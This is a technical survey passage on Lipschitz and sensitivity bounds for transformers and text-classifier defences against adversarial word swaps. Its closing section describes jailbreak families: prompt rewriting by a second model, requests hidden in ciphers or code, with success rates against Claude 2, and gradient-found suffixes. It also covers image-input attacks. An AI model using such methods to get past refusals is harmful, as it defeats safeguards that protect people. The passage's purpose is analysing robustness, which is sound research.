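The argument extends to several layers. After the first layer, the output at the changed token's position may differ greatly, because the residual connection copies the change, but the output at every other position differs only by order 1/n. In the next layer, each of these other positions again gives the changed position a weight of order 1/n and averages the small changes from the rest. Its total change is therefore still of order 1/n, though the constant grows with every layer.

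The constant matters in practice because two outputs of length at most 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the one-layer bound is informative only when n exceeds 2e^(2c). This threshold is about 15 tokens for c = 1 but about a billion for c = 10, and trained language models can have much larger values of c.

This result is compatible with the attention bounds that grow like √n, because Hahn's result concerns the effect of one changed token on one other output, while a Lipschitz constant allows all the tokens to change and the Frobenius norm combines the changes in all the outputs. For example, under uniform attention over 100 tokens, moving one token by 1 moves each output by 0.01, but moving every token by 1 in the same direction moves each output by 1.

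The two results also apply at different lengths. The √n growth stops once n reaches roughly e^(2c), and Hahn's limit becomes informative only above about that length. Even then, an attacker who can replace a tenth of the words can combine the effects of the replacements, so the limit on the total change doesn't shrink as the text gets longer.

### Parity and confidence

Some tasks require the output to change a lot when a single token changes. For example, the parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Hahn proved that when the next symbol depends on parity, a transformer that satisfies the 1/n limit can achieve a cross-entropy no better than chance as strings get longer. Cross-entropy is a loss that penalizes low confidence in correct answers as well as wrong answers.

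Chiang and Cholak (2022) stress in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that the limit is on the transformer's confidence. A transformer can still classify every string correctly, but for long strings the probability it assigns to the right answer can be only slightly above one half.

They found that multiplying the attention scores by log n solves this problem. Suppose one token among 100 has a score of 2 and the rest have 0. Its attention weight is 0.07, and multiplying the scores by log 100 raises it to 0.99. The largest score now grows with n, so e^(2c)/n no longer shrinks. This helps a model base its answer on one token, such as the first.

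Layer normalization can also break the 1/n limit. Without the stabilizing ε, it can turn differences of order 1/n between tokens into differences of fixed size, however large n is, if the coordinates within each token vary little.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied the cost of this escape. They use average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings. An extended definition covers functions with other outputs:

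| Function | Output | Average sensitivity, n bits | For n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of ones is even | n | 25 |
| Majority | Whether most bits are ones | About 0.8√n | 4.0 |
| First | The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | The average, with bits written as 1 and −1 | 1/n | 0.04 |

They define a model's blowup as the product, over its layers, of the largest factor by which layer normalization multiplies any token. They prove that

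C · (average squared blowup) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of heads per layer and C grows with the sizes of the model's weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost like √n, so a model for longer strings needs larger weights or more blowup. For the other three functions, it doesn't grow.

A second theorem concerns sharpness, which is how much a model's outputs change when one adds a small random vector to its weights. For a wide model that computes parity, the mean squared change approaches 1 as the strings get longer, however small the added vector is. The correct outputs are 1 and −1, so a model that always output 0 would have the same squared error. A model can represent parity, but on long strings almost any small change to its weights makes it fail.

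Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformer encoders on each function at lengths from 4 to 30, with 10 random starts per length, and discarded runs that didn't learn the function. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased.

They also tracked 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity. Just as the loss fell to zero, sharpness jumped and blowup rose slightly but suddenly. Weight decay then shrank the weights while blowup grew exponentially, as the trade-off predicts.

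Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. If a model outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step needs only the previous result and one new bit. In a model trained this way, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

The theorems describe encoders on very long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether models with causal masks have the same limits. Low average sensitivity doesn't rule out adversarial examples. On a string with 13 ones and 12 zeros, flipping any of the 13 ones changes the majority, although the average sensitivity over all 25-bit strings is only about 4. An attacker can look for texts similarly close to a decision boundary.

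### Training text classifiers to be less sensitive

Bouri and Saoud bound each partial derivative of a layer separately. Each entry M_ij of their growth bound matrix M is at least as large as |∂f_i/∂x_j| for every allowed input. If each input coordinate j changes by δ_j, output i therefore changes by at most Σ_j M_ij|δ_j|. During training, they add the sum of the entries of M to the loss.

They derived these matrices for convolutional networks, for LSTMs (recurrent networks that read one word at a time) and for S4, a more recent sequential design, but not for attention. The tests used IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in 10 topics. Three attacks searched for harmful synonym swaps in 1,000 test texts per dataset. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM that reads in both directions. ASCC is an earlier defence that trains on the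 region spanned by each word's synonyms:

| Dataset and training | No attack | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, ASCC | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| IMDB, growth bound matrix | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers, ordinary | 74.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, ASCC | 70.7 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, growth bound matrix | 73.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.6 |

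Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it is accuracy under the PSO attack, so a stronger attack could lower it. The reduction in their bound also explains little of the improvement. On IMDB, training reduced the sum of the LSTM's matrix entries from 96.5 to 45.3. Halving the bound would only double a certified radius if the score gaps stayed the same, yet accuracy under PWWS rose from almost zero to 77%.

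*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) extends the method to attention. It bounds the derivative of every output coordinate of an attention layer with respect to every input coordinate, using intervals that contain all possible scores, weights and values. The training penalty is the sum of these bounds over all layers.

They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. TextFooler swaps synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to propose replacements, and TextBugger combines several kinds of edits. Each attack again used 1,000 test texts per dataset:

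| Dataset and training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| IMDB, best earlier result listed | – | 84.4 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| IMDB, ART | 91.9 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| QNLI, ordinary | 90.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| QNLI, best earlier result listed | – | 27.6 | 21.4 | 37.1 |
| QNLI, ART | 90.7 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 42.3 |

ART took 4.5 minutes per pass through the IMDB training data, about the same as ordinary training. FreeLB++, which trains on attacked examples, took 50 minutes.

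Comparisons with earlier defences are less reliable. The 2025 paper reported 90.6% under TextFooler on IMDB for an LSTM that reads BERT's embeddings, but *ART* omits this result from its table. The two papers also give different results for the same defences against the same attack. SAFER, a smoothing method, scores 9.5% in one and 39.5% in the other. In a separate test of the penalty's weight, *ART* reports 99.76% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews, almost eight points above its main result. A different penalty weight is unlikely to explain this gap.

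Bouri and colleagues also report that 93.8% of IMDB predictions are certified against embedding changes of length 1. This certificate isn't valid because it bounds how far the winning score can fall but not how far another score can rise, and because it relies on an approximated gradient.

Both papers also state, incorrectly, that the largest entry of their bounds is a Lipschitz constant. For the function x₁ + … + x₁₀₀, every derivative is 1, but raising all 100 inputs by 1 raises the output by 100. When changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the correct bound is the largest row sum. The training penalties are still reasonable, because the sum of all the entries is at least as large as any row sum.

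*ART* applies the same penalty to image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, one of its models was slightly more accurate under PGD (26.3%) than under the one-step FGSM attack (25.5%). PGD should be the stronger attack, so this suggests that the PGD attack was poorly tuned.

### Nearby embeddings and next-word probabilities

One can bound the change in the next-word probabilities of a model that generates text. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vector that a transformer computes for the whole context. The score of each possible next word is the dot product of this vector with the word's output embedding. If no output embedding is longer than L, moving the context vector by a distance δ changes each score by at most Lδ.

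The sum in the softmax denominator can also change by a factor of at most e^(Lδ), so each log-probability changes by at most 2Lδ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference in log-probability between the two distributions, is therefore also at most 2Lδ. If the transformer has Lipschitz bound L_f from its input embeddings to the context vector, one can replace δ in these bounds with L_f times the Frobenius norm of the change in the embeddings.

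Suppose L = 1 and two contexts have vectors 0.1 apart. The ratio between two words' probabilities can then change by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the most likely next word has probability 0.5 and the second most likely has 0.3, their ratio is 1.67, which is greater than 1.22, so the most likely word stays the same.

The smaller L_f is, the larger the prompt changes this certificate covers. If L_f is as large as 10²⁶⁴, the bound that Newhouse and colleagues calculated for their most accurate language model, the certificate covers no word swaps. Balasundaram and colleagues use their result to justify sharing word statistics between similar contexts, not to certify robustness. This sharing improved simple models that predict each word from the previous one.

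### Measurements of prompt sensitivity

Language models can give different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimate the change in the log-probability of the correct answer as at most

‖gradient‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

where h₀ and h₁ are the model's internal vectors for the two prompts at a given layer. The gradient is the local slope at h₀, so the formula is reliable only when the two vectors are close.

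They tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 examples from each of five datasets. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of gradient and distance still grew. At a distance of 70, the straight-line approximation may be poor.

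The product correlated strongly with an existing score of prompt sensitivity. This is the closest published evidence that Jacobian size matters for prompts, but the product includes the distance between the prompts' vectors as well as the gradient, so the correlation doesn't show that gradient norms alone predict sensitivity. Liu and Chu also found that setting the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive, as expected, since this removes the difference between the prompts at that layer.

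*Chaos in reason* (2026) measures the spectral norms of Jacobians inside language models to study how the models' internal states evolve during reasoning. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language models with smaller Jacobian norms or Lipschitz constants are harder to jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks and image inputs

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three main families of attack: those that use a second model to keep rewriting the prompt, those that hide the request in a cipher or in program code, and those that use gradients to find a string of tokens to append. Details such as the choice of programming language can change the success rate a lot. One attack that hides requests in code succeeded against Claude 2 in 24% of cases with Python and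 74% with Go.

These changes are much larger than a synonym swap. Even a short appended string contains dozens of characters, but LipsLev's reported certificates cover one or two edits. Many jailbreaks also work through their meaning. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, many lead the model through a chain of reasoning that makes the harmful answer seem justified.

A Lipschitz bound strong enough to cover complete rewrites of a prompt would make the model useless. As in the earlier language model example, suppose unrelated embeddings are about 1.4 apart in root mean square distance. A certified radius well above 1.4 in the max-token norm would then cover nearly every prompt of the same length. The model would have to give the same answer to all of them, so it could not refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one. Lipschitz bounds are better suited to typos and synonyms,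 which should not change the answer.

Models that accept images as well as text give attackers a continuous input again. An attacker can adjust the pixels in small steps by following the gradient, so a certified radius too small to cover any word swap can still be meaningful for the image. The attacker also controls every image token at once. If an image supplies 196 of 1,000 tokens, Hahn's limit on the influence of a single token gives little protection, because the attacker can combine the effects of all 196.
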